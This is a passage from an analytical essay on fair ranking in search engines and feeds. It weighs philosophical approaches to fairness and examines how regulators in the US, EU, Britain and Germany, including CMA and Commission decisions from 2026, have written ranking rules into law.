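Part of the case does not depend on Anderson. American police generally need a warrant to search a home, although they would probably catch more criminals without one, and courts generally do not make spouses testify against each other. Anyone who accepts these rules already accepts that public safety sometimes gives way to other values, so they cannot dismiss Zhang's proposal merely because it would make predictions less accurate.

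A theory of justice can therefore end the regress only for people who accept its premises. Arguments like the one about warrants can lead more people to accept those premises, but an operator that ranked pages by Anderson's theory would still be imposing it on people who reject them.

### Whether people agree

If nearly everyone shared the same premises, the regress would do little harm. Skirpan and Gorelick borrow a distinction from the philosopher Richard Rorty between normal objectives, which people agree on, and abnormal ones, which they don't. Almost everyone agrees that a program that looks for tumours in medical scans should be as accurate as possible, but people disagree a great deal about predicting who will reoffend. Ranking involves both kinds of objective. A list of football scores should have the latest result first, but nobody has found an order for political news that all sides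 accept.

People can disagree even about a small problem that affects them all in the same way. British researchers ran an exercise in which students scored coursework topics from 1 to 7, and no two could receive the same topic. Of the five algorithms that assigned the topics, one maximised the students' total score, one raised the lowest score as far as possible and one kept the scores as close together as possible. The other two worked like the second and third but had to keep the total at 70% or more of its maximum.

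Suppose Ann scores one topic 7 and another 4, while Ben scores the same topics 4 and 2. If Ann gets the first topic, their scores are 7 and 2, totalling 9. If Ben gets it, their scores are 4 and 4, totalling 8. The algorithm that maximises the total gives the first topic to Ann, and the other four give it to Ben.

The researchers asked the students to rank the algorithms twice, once knowing only who got which topic and once also knowing the criteria. Different students preferred different algorithms, and their preferences depended on whether they knew the criteria. Self-interest could explain some of the disagreement, since Ann does better under one algorithm and Ben under the others. It does not easily explain why learning the criteria affected their preferences, since this changed nobody's topic. Students apparently cared about the reason for a result as well as the result.

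People could choose different definitions depending on whether a poll shows them finished rankings or describes the rules behind them. A pollster who hopes to find the right definition would then need a reason to trust one poll over the other, such as the view that people should know how a system works before they judge it.

### Relying on a fair procedure

People who disagree about the right ranking might still agree on a fair way to choose one. Skirpan and Gorelick argue that a machine learning system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the particular setting and give the people affected a way to accept or reject it. They describe how Facebook classified teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless". Researchers had already published peer-reviewed work predicting mental health from social media, so the technique seemed acceptable, but users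 were angry when they found out. Testing whether the classifier worked equally well for every group would not have addressed their complaint, because they objected to the classifier existing at all.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020) borrows a more detailed procedure from health care. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" for insurers and health services that cannot pay for every treatment. It requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons, and to rely on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant. It also requires a way to appeal and revise decisions, and a way to enforce these requirements.

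Under these conditions, Google would have had to tell Foundem in 2006 why it was demoting pages with little original text. Foundem could have replied that a price-comparison site naturally has little, and Google would have had to consider whether its reason applied to such a site. Foundem might have lost the appeal, but it would have learned within weeks why its pages had been demoted, instead of spending years trying to find out.

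Publishing the reasons can make a ranking worse. Hardt's paper for the 2013 conference responded to the law professor Frank Pasquale, who largely blamed secrecy for the failures of credit scoring. The finance industry says that people would manipulate their scores if they knew how the scoring worked, and Hardt does not find this unreasonable. He once read that the number of books in a family's home predicts a child's success at high school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would buy books, and the number would stop predicting anything. Similarly, if a search engine announced a minimum amount of original text, it would soon fill up with padded pages.

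Hardt wonders whether researchers could design algorithms that provably resist manipulation. Until they do, an operator could publish its general reason, that pages should offer readers something new, and keep the exact threshold secret. Outsiders could not check whether it applied that threshold consistently, so they would depend more on an independent body that could hear appeals and inspect the system.

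Participatory design lets the people affected by a ranking write its rule. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a service that matches donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and employees built models of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each new donation, every model ranked the organisations, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues reported that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of the food, and helped reveal inconsistencies in the service's earlier decisions.

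The method still requires someone to decide how much each group's vote should count. Suppose donors and volunteers put a nearby organisation first, while recipients and employees put a needier one first. If the groups have equal weight, the two organisations tie, and giving any group slightly more weight breaks the tie. A search engine's operator would face a harder version of this problem, because it would have to decide how much weight to give readers relative to publishers, and find a way to consult publishers whose pages nobody has seen.

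Defenders of procedure can reply that people agree more easily on procedures than on results. Publishers who will never agree on how to share exposure may all accept that nobody should judge their own case and that those who lose should be told why. These are moral premises too, so a good procedure does not end the regress, and a procedure that respects them can still produce a bad rule. But a good procedure lets people who lost come back with new evidence or a better argument.

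### Keeping many rankings in use

An alternative is to allow several rankings instead of looking for one correct one. A social network can let users choose between the newest posts and an algorithmic feed, and employers can rank applicants by different standards. Jain and colleagues support this approach with the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places that people have to pass through to reach an opportunity.

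In one thought experiment, only warriors are rich and respected, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children usually win because their parents feed them better and teach them to fight. If the society sent every child to the same academy from birth, the contest would be fair by most definitions. The objection would then be that the society has only one contest, which leaves a child with a gift for music no way to succeed.

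Fishkin judges a bottleneck by its legitimacy, meaning how well its makers can justify it, and by its severity. A severe bottleneck strictly controls access to many opportunities for many people. Jain and colleagues think reducing severity is more urgent, and that an observer can assess severity from the pattern of outcomes alone.

Suppose 100 people apply to ten employers, each of which interviews 20 of them. If all ten employers use the same ranking, the same 20 people get ten interviews each and the other 80 get none. If the ten rankings are unrelated, each person has a 0.8 chance of missing out at each employer and a 0.107 chance (0.8 to the power of ten) of missing out at all of them, so only about 11 people get no interview. An auditor can calculate these numbers without deciding who deserved an interview. Jain and colleagues note that over 30% of the Fortune 100, the largest American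 companies, used the same service to screen résumés.

On their account, having different employers, models and criteria is useful only if it gives different sorts of people a chance. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm controls all opportunities but gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. People in that society have plenty of opportunity despite having a single decision-maker. Foundem was in the opposite position, since it could appear on several search engines but depended mostly on Google for its traffic.

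Pluralism makes a bad criterion less harmful, which helps when nobody can prove which criterion is best. But it still requires moral judgements, such as giving severity priority over legitimacy and choosing which opportunities matter. The fall from 80 rejected applicants to 11 is good if most of those applicants could do the job. If they were mainly fraudsters with forged degrees, most people would prefer the employers to share a ranking that kept them out.

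Letting each user choose a ranking raises a further difficulty, because one person's choices can change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 American users in May 2025 for *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems* (2025). Of these, 57 believed their activity affected other people's recommendations, and 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence others' feeds. Of the 20 who had boosted something, 16 wanted to promote particular sources they liked or morally supported. Fedorova and colleagues also asked whether platforms promote different groups' content fairly, but they do not report the answers. Their results show that some users try to correct the distribution of exposure, but not how many consider it unfair.

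Of the 20 users who had held back from engaging, eight wanted to stop content they considered harmful from spreading, and seven gave political reasons. When a user holds back to correct what spreads, others may therefore see it as suppression.

These efforts could have large effects if enough people joined in. Fedorova and colleagues simulated readers on the book site Goodreads, with a recommender that simplifies the pattern of tastes and so tends to lose minority ones. When a third or half of the romance readers reviewed extra books in a less popular genre, the total benefit to all readers rose by 8% to 10%. For some minority groups the gain was as much as fifteenfold. The effect depended on a fairly narrow range of recommender settings, so a real site might behave differently. The romance readers were generous, but supporters of a conspiracy theory could use the same technique to push it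 into other people's feeds, so the operator would have to decide which campaigns to allow.

### Whether a ranking can be fair on its own

All of these answers assume that a ranking is the kind of thing that can be fair. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that decision-making algorithms in general are. He argues that fairness has little bearing on what happens to people if it is a statistical property of an algorithm. If it is a property of the whole system, including the organisation that uses the algorithm and the people subject to it, nobody can assess it by examining the algorithm alone.

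Narayanan gives the example of Retorio, software that assesses job applicants from videos. It gave the same video a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this might pass an audit for gender bias and still demean everyone who has to perform for it. He also cites a study of Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. An audit of the scores alone would not have revealed this difference between judges.

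The argument applies only partly to ranking. A risk score affects a defendant through a judge, who may ignore it, while a feed shows posts directly to readers. Exposure is also much closer to what providers want than an error rate is to what defendants want, so an auditor who finds that a publisher has lost nearly all its exposure has learned something important about its prospects. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics, but thinks nobody should treat them as constraints a system must satisfy.

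He is right that the order of a list cannot show whether a provider had any remedy for a mistake. He considers the lack of appeals a major cause of harm from automated decisions. In the Netherlands, the government used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the prime minister and his whole cabinet resigned over the resulting scandal. The Raffs complained that Foundem had no timely way to appeal. That complaint is about Google as an organisation, and a better definition of relevance would not have answered it.

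Other disputes come down to political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a chosen area. Narayanan thinks considering only cost is unjust because it perpetuates older inequalities. He does not think scholars can decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should repair, because almost any answer fits some definition of fairness. In his view, that decision belongs to democratic politics, which includes public debate as well as elections.

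Narayanan also uses a 1959 article by Charles Lindblom that challenges the order of reasoning in the regress. Lindblom argued that administrators discover their values by comparing specific policies, rather than settling their values before looking for a policy that fits. They learn how much they care about speed or accuracy by noticing which policy they prefer. They can agree that a policy is good without agreeing on the reason. A regulator could similarly show readers and publishers several complete rankings of the six pages and adopt one that everybody can tolerate.

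Surveys can make such comparisons more precise. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk score can identify people who should be jailed before trial. Researchers could similarly ask readers how many irrelevant results they would accept in return for hearing from more publishers.

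Agreement on a few examples does not settle how a search engine should rank pages for the millions of queries that nobody has discussed. Software needs explicit goals, and Narayanan suggests working these out while building and testing a system, when people can see what each goal leads to. He warns that the most persistent and persuasive party may otherwise get its way. He says algorithms that allocate organs for transplant have prioritized utilitarian considerations, such as the number of lives saved, without much public awareness or debate.

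Democratic politics also has weaknesses as the final source of the criterion. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, so a vote might leave disadvantaged groups no better off. Voting on ranking carries a further danger that voting on delivery zones does not, because voters get much of their information from search engines and feeds. A majority that controlled the order of the news could rank the arguments against it so low that few people saw them, and the minority would lose its best chance of reversing the decision.

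Anyone who leaves the criterion to politics therefore has to protect some things from majority vote, such as critics' ability to publish and readers' ability to find what they write. Those limits need a moral defence, which a vote cannot provide. Once a legislature has chosen a rule within them, companies and courts can treat the question as settled in practice, while people who think the rule unjust can keep campaigning to change it.

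## How regulators have written fair ranking into law

Regulators have been setting rules for rankings for more than forty years. Most of the main rules either name reasons that must not influence the order or require an operator to treat other companies as it treats itself, and none contains a formula for sharing out exposure.

### Airline reservation screens

In the early 1980s, travel agents in the United States looked up flights on computer systems owned by airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest, and United owned Apollo. An agent typed in a route and a date and got a list that could run to several screens. The owners put their own flights on the first screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum cite a figure that agents made 90% of their bookings from that screen. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the airline had built its system for this preferential display.

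In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, forbade computer reservation systems to order flights by any factor directly or indirectly related to an airline's identity. The systems could use any other criteria, such as departure time or journey length, if they applied them consistently to every airline. Their operators also had to tell anyone who asked what the criteria were and how much each one counted.

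An inspector could test whether a system used the airline's identity by swapping the airline codes on two flights and checking whether the order changed. The ban on using it rested on the view that airlines should win passengers through their service, not by owning the system that displays the flights. The owners could still choose the other criteria and their weights. Suppose one flight leaves exactly when the traveller wants and takes 300 minutes, and another leaves 90 minutes later and takes 180. A system that adds the wait to the journey time and ranks the lowest total first puts the second flight ahead, with 270 against 300. If each minute of waiting counts double, the second flight's total rises to 360 and the first flight moves ahead. An airline with slow but well-timed flights would prefer the second formula, although neither formula mentions airlines.

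The owners could also rank connections on a single airline above those that required changing airlines. Many passengers prefer to stay with one airline, but ranking connections this way helped airlines with large domestic networks, including the owners of Sabre and Apollo. It hurt foreign airlines that could fly passengers across the Atlantic but not onward to cities such as Phoenix. The Department of Transportation, which took over the rules, later made every system offer at least one display that didn't favor single-airline connections. It let the rules lapse in 2004, by which time the American airlines had largely sold their stakes in the systems.

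### Google Shopping

The European Commission relied on much more measurement when it fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google showed that service in a box at or near the top of the page, while the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. By the Commission's figures, traffic to Google's service in Britain had grown 45-fold since the abuse began, and some rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic there after Google demoted them.

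The Commission also had evidence that position itself affected clicks. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, as the logarithmic model of attention predicts. But beyond the first page, as with Foundem, clicks fell much more steeply than the model predicts. The top result on page two got about 1% of all clicks, compared with 35% for the top result on page one.

The Commission objected because Google spared its own service the demotions that rivals suffered, and so used its dominance in search to gain an advantage in a separate market. It said that it had no objection to Google's algorithms or to demotions as such, and these figures alone did not make Google's conduct unlawful. The external criterion was competition on the merits, the principle that a dominant company should win customers by offering something better.

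Google appealed twice and lost both times, finally in the Court of Justice in September 2024. The court upheld the finding of abuse because comparison sites depended on Google's traffic, users concentrated on the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost. It did not accept that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products. The rule also applies only to dominant companies, so a search engine with a 3% market share could rank its own service first without breaking it.

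The Commission had ordered Google to give rivals equal treatment but let Google decide how. Google invited rival comparison services to bid against its own for places in the shopping box. The bidding rules were the same for everyone, but rivals paid their winning bids to Google, while the money Google's own service bid stayed within the company. People still dispute whether this was enough. Google told a tribunal that it was, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded the payments company Klarna damages for harm to comparison shopping, according to Rijo (2026), *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

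### Britain's fair ranking requirement

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, imposed a broader rule on Google on 17 June 2026, and Google must comply by 17 December. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers unpaid results but not advertisements. It includes results within AI Overviews and AI Mode, where Google's AI writes an answer, and how high Google places such features relative to ordinary results.

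Google must rank by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". In particular, it must not take into account whether a publisher

- advertises with Google
- has other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google
- has refused to let Google use its content in AI features or in services other than search
- has exercised its contractual or statutory rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies.

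An engineer with access to the ranking system could test for the four barred considerations. For example, they could mark a publisher as an advertiser, change nothing else and see whether its pages moved in the ranking. The test would miss indirect advantages. If a retailer's advertisements bring in visitors, and some of them link to its site, those links may raise its position. The retailer would then have gained from advertising, even though Google never considered whether it advertised.

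During the consultation, a few respondents, including the travel companies Skyscanner and Trainline, asked for a clearer definition of "objective". They wanted the criteria to rest on standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied briefly in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that a plain reading of the word is clear enough.

In ordinary use, an objective criterion is one that doesn't depend on the feelings or opinions of the person applying it. A page's word count and its publisher's turnover are both objective, but few people would want a search engine to sort by either. Readers care much more about whether a page explains its subject well, which is harder to judge objectively. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* fill part of this gap by calling for factors that give users the most relevant and high-quality results for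 their query. The regulator has therefore chosen relevance and quality as the aim, and Grimmelmann's complaint that relevance is too vague to enforce applies here too.

The requirement does not specify how exposure should depend on relevance. A search engine that sorted the six pages in the earlier example by relevance would comply, even though the small publishers would get little of the exposure. It could also give more weight to links, which would help well-known publishers, as long as it did so to improve its results.

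The missing definition would matter most if Google used a bad reason that is not on the list, for example if it demoted a newspaper for criticising the company. Criticism is not advertising, a contract or the exercise of a right against Google, so the CMA would have to argue that the reason was not objective or was discriminatory. The outcome would depend on what those words mean.

The duty to treat Google's own products equally also has limits. Google may design a flights box that uses only its own data, but it must decide how high to place the box using the same criteria, such as relevance and quality, that it applies to other companies' content. A rival flight-comparison site can complain that the box is too high on the page, but not about being left out of it.

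New features are exempt from this duty for up to six months. Google had argued that it needs time to find out where a new feature belongs, and that the rule might otherwise discourage innovation. It wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to extend the period just by notifying the regulator. The CMA limited the exemption to new features and to the shortest time necessary, and required Google to ask permission for anything more. The four barred considerations remain barred during the exemption.

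The exemption is reasonable, since nobody can know how useful a feature is before people have used it. But if Google puts a new shopping feature at the top for a six-month trial, position bias will bring it extra clicks. Unless Google corrects for them, those clicks may help the feature stay there after the exemption ends.

### Who can complain in Britain

Google must give publishers 30 business days' notice of a significant change that they can do something about, such as a new policy against sites that stop the browser's back button from working. It must give 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Google may withhold details that would help people manipulate its results.

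After a change, publishers can tell Google that the change is harming a British market in a way that its stated purpose does not explain. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days of the rollout ending, Google has another 15 business days to send the details to the CMA. The CMA then considers whether the change is damaging a market and, if so, discusses remedies with Google. The CMA can also raise a change on its own initiative.

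Google suggested the threshold of 50 publishers, which is an odd measure of harm. The CMA counts separate brands and sites as separate publishers even if one company owns them. A newspaper group with 50 local titles could therefore reach the threshold alone, but 49 independent shops could not, even if they had all lost most of their visitors. Some respondents wanted the CMA to consider lost revenue and visibility instead of relying on the number of complaints. That would have measured harm more directly, but Google objected that assessing the damage to each complainant would be subjective and onerous.

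Publishers cannot use this route to challenge the purpose of a change, or to complain only that they have fallen in the rankings relative to another publisher. Individual publishers have a separate route when Google's staff have manually acted against them. Google should normally answer a request to reconsider within 14 business days, and it must offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually removed from its index.

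These rules would have given Foundem only part of what it wanted. In 2006 it might have learned six weeks in advance that Google would demote pages with little original text. It could not have challenged that purpose or complained only about its own fall in the rankings, and the route for manual actions would not have covered a change in the algorithm. It would have needed 49 other publishers to join it in arguing that Google was damaging the market for price comparison.

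The CMA also dropped a proposal for an initial independent audit of Google's ranking. Google will instead submit a compliance plan, then report every six months in the first year and, if all goes well, once a year after that. The CMA can still demand information or open an investigation. No respondent to the consultation proposed a specific metric for judging whether the requirement works, so the CMA expects to rely heavily on the views of Google and the businesses affected.

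### The Commission's decision of July 2026

Five weeks after the British rule appeared, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had broken the Digital Markets Act. Article 6(5) of the act bars a few very large platforms, called "gatekeepers", from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

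According to Rijo's account of the 153-page text, the Commission asked whether each box on Google's results page was a separate service from the search engine, whether other companies offered something similar that Google also ranked, and whether Google treated its own version more favourably.

To answer the first question, the Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box is a separate service if it lets users filter and compare offers on the results page with a view to buying, or do something other than search the internet, such as translate a phrase. A box can also be separate because its content doesn't come from a search of the web at large. For example, when someone types "play solitaire", Google offers a game that its own programmers wrote, and it fills its sports results mostly with data licensed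 from a chosen group of suppliers.

The Commission identified nine such services. Six help people buy or find something: Google Maps and the services for products, flights, trains, hotels and local places. The other three provide translations, sports results and games.

For the second question, the Commission judged whether services were similar by what they do, without asking whether customers would switch between them. The German football site Kicker can therefore count as similar to Google's sports box even if few readers see the two as substitutes.

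For the third, it compared how prominent the services were. The Commission's press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), says Google's own services got places at the top of the page, enhanced visuals and filters that similar services did not. Rijo adds that Google's products box opened a preview with prices, ratings and shipping costs, and that Google had a products tab at the top of the page, while no rival had a tab. Buttons for directions led to Google Maps, while rival services had no comparable link to their own maps.

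Anyone can check most of these facts by looking at the results page. The Commission did not have to measure lost traffic or show that consumers had suffered, as it had tried to do in the Shopping case. Legislators had already made the value judgement that gatekeepers should not favour themselves, for the sake of what the Act calls contestable and fair markets, so the Commission could establish a breach with a fairly simple comparison.

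Alphabet mainly disputed the first step. It argued that the law allows search results in any format, including direct answers, and that searching all websites is a minimum condition for being a search engine, not a limit on what a search engine may show. It also argued that a box is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, which the Commission would have to prove with evidence about users. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but replied that a box's purpose depends on its functions and the tasks it performs, not on what users think they are doing.

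Alphabet has a point about users. Someone who searches for flights to Rome probably wants flights, and may not care whether a list of prices counts as search. If a search engine is meant to give people the most useful answer, putting that list first could serve that purpose. The Commission reads the purpose more narrowly, as leading people to what is on the web. Evidence about users could show which reading serves them better, but legislators may also want to protect rivals whose services would improve only if people could find them.

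The same flights box can be legal in Britain and illegal in the European Union. In Britain, Google may fill the box with its own data if the box merits its place on the page. In the European Union, the box's filters and comparisons help make it a separate service, and Google breaks EU law by giving other companies' similar services less prominence.

### The remedy and the fine

The Commission fined Alphabet €460 million for favouring its own services in search, and another €430 million over its app store. According to Rijo, the first fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover of roughly €357 billion, and the legal maximum was 10%. The breach had lasted about 28 months. The Commission set the fine at this level partly because it had made very few decisions under the Act. If Alphabet still doesn't comply, the Commission could make a further decision to impose penalties of up to 5%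 of average daily turnover, or about €49 million a day. At the maximum rate, these would exceed the original fine in ten days.

Alphabet had 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services as much prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence its own services received. Both would satisfy a demand for equality, but users would see very different pages. In IntelliNews' *EU fines Google €890mn over search self-preferencing, Play Store rules*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that compliance was forcing the company to remove instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. The decision did not require this. But space on the page is limited, so if Google gave other services equal prominence instead, it would have to decide which ones get it.

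Suppose Google gives its own flights box one large space and the highest-ranked rival another of the same size. Rivals as a class now have as much prominence as Google, but if there are ten of them, nine have gained nothing. Rotating all ten through the second space would give each a tenth of the time there. The order to treat others fairly relative to Google's own services does not determine which arrangement is right. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued by industry groups on the day of the decision, welcomed the finding but similarly said that the central issue, how compliance would work in practice, remained unresolved.

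Google had already begun testing changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results, which the European Commission called substantial progress. The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the Commission said it would keep discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them.

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the search decision. Such an appeal would not suspend its duty to comply. On 29 September it announced an appeal against different orders under the same Act, which require it to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports.

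### Germany's use of published criteria

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, comes closer to a purely descriptive test. It requires search engines, social networks and similar services to publish the main criteria they use to select and order content, and the weight of each. Section 94 forbids services with a particularly strong influence on the visibility of journalism from discriminating against it.

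A service discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, for or against a particular provider, without an objectively justified reason. The regulator compares the ranking with the service's own description of it, so it doesn't have to decide what a good ranking would be. If a search engine's published criteria for ranking news are freshness and relevance, but it always puts one newspaper lower than those criteria imply, the regulator can show this by experiment.

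This part of the rule mostly requires a service to follow the criteria it publishes. A service could comply by publishing criteria so vague that almost any order fits them, or by announcing that it favours newspapers that pay. The treaty therefore also treats criteria as discriminatory if they systematically and unfairly hinder providers. That closes the loophole, but a regulator then has to decide which hindrances are unfair. Ranking by freshness hinders a monthly magazine, for example, and most people would accept that in a search for today's news but not in a search for the causes of a war.

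Applying the words "objectively justified" also requires judgement. In November 2020, Google agreed with the German health ministry to show material from the ministry's website in prominent boxes when people searched for common illnesses. Publishers of health journalism objected. A Munich court stopped the arrangement in February 2021 under competition law, and a regional media authority also opened a case under the treaty. People who think official medical advice deserves priority will see a good reason for the boxes, while those who think the state should not get a privileged place among the media will see them as an example of what section 94 should prevent.

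The rule's stated purpose in the treaty is to protect diversity of opinion, so it protects news publishers and leaves price-comparison sites like Foundem to competition law. Usually only the affected provider can start a case, although the authorities may act on their own when a breach is obvious. A small publisher that falls in the ranking may not be able to tell whether the criteria or a departure from them caused the fall.

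### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

American courts often begin by asking whether the state may interfere with a ranking at all. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a claim by Search King, a company Google had demoted, because it regarded Google's rankings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Grimmelmann took much the same view of Foundem's ranking.

The Supreme Court considered the ordering of feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large social networks from suppressing views, especially conservative ones. The Texas law forbade them to remove a post, reduce its reach or deny it equal visibility because of its viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But a majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it uses its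 own standards to select and order other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. On this view, a state may not force a platform to change the mix merely because the state prefers a different balance of opinions.

The Texas law also barred platforms from ranking posts for a particular reason, their viewpoint. An auditor could have tested this precisely by changing a post's viewpoint and measuring its reach, but that would not have answered the majority's objection to barring this reason. Platforms demote posts that praise Nazism or encourage self-harm because of what the posts say, and a rule against considering viewpoint would stop them.

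The majority did not decide whether the same protection extends to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of its own. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the majority, suggested that the answer might be different for an algorithm that automatically shows people what it predicts they will like. The more an operator insists that its algorithm merely measures relevance, the less the result resembles an editor's opinion. If the operator claims an editor's freedom, it can hardly deny that editorial values are involved.

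In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court held that an Ohio newspaper had unlawfully tried to keep a monopoly by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. Freedom of the press did not excuse it. An American rule against punishing publishers for their business dealings would therefore probably have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than one that requires a balance of views. The First Amendment limits how governments may regulate a ranking, but a protected ranking may still be unfair to the people in it.

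### Whether to list bad reasons or define fairness

We can compare these rules by applying them to the same four cases. The entries are interpretations of the three texts, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| What the search engine does | Britain | European Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotes a newspaper that stops advertising | Banned | Probably banned | Banned unless justified, if its published criteria don't mention this |
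| Gives its own flights box filters and a prominence that rivals lack | Allowed if the box earns its position | Banned | Outside the rule |
| Gives more weight to links, so that small news publishers fall | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned only if it unfairly hinders them |
| Demotes a newspaper for criticising the company | Depends on "objective" | Depends on "fair" | Banned unless justified, if its published criteria don't mention this |

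The first case is the easiest because nobody has to work out how much exposure the newspaper deserves. People who disagree about equal exposure, merit and need can all agree that the newspaper should not lose readers because it cancelled an advertisement. An investigator also has a definite question to answer: whether the cancellation affected the ranking. For this kind of partiality, a list of barred reasons works better than a general definition of fairness.

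Each item on the list still needs a justification. From 1998 the search engine GoTo.com ranked results by how much advertisers paid for each click and displayed the price beside each result. Its users knew that advertisers paid for their positions, and some may have reasoned that a company willing to pay had something worth offering. The British ban on considering whether a publisher advertises makes sense for unpaid results because readers take those results to be the search engine's best answer. Without that expectation, or some other view about what readers and publishers are owed, there would be no reason to treat payment differently from any other ranking criterion.

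A list is much less helpful in the third case, because the small publishers have lost readers although nobody used a barred reason. If a legislature thinks they have a claim to more exposure, it has to say how much, by choosing among equal exposure, proportional exposure and the other rules researchers have proposed. The British and European rules avoid that choice, which makes them easier to agree on but leaves the small publishers without a remedy unless the search engine has broken another rule.

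A list also cannot cover every bad reason. Lawmakers can add criticism of the company once someone has thought of that reason, but an operator may find another reason or a criterion that has the same effect. All three laws therefore also contain broader words such as "objective", "fair" and "unfairly". These words let a regulator deal with unforeseen cases, provided that it can explain to both the operator and the publisher why the reason should not have counted.
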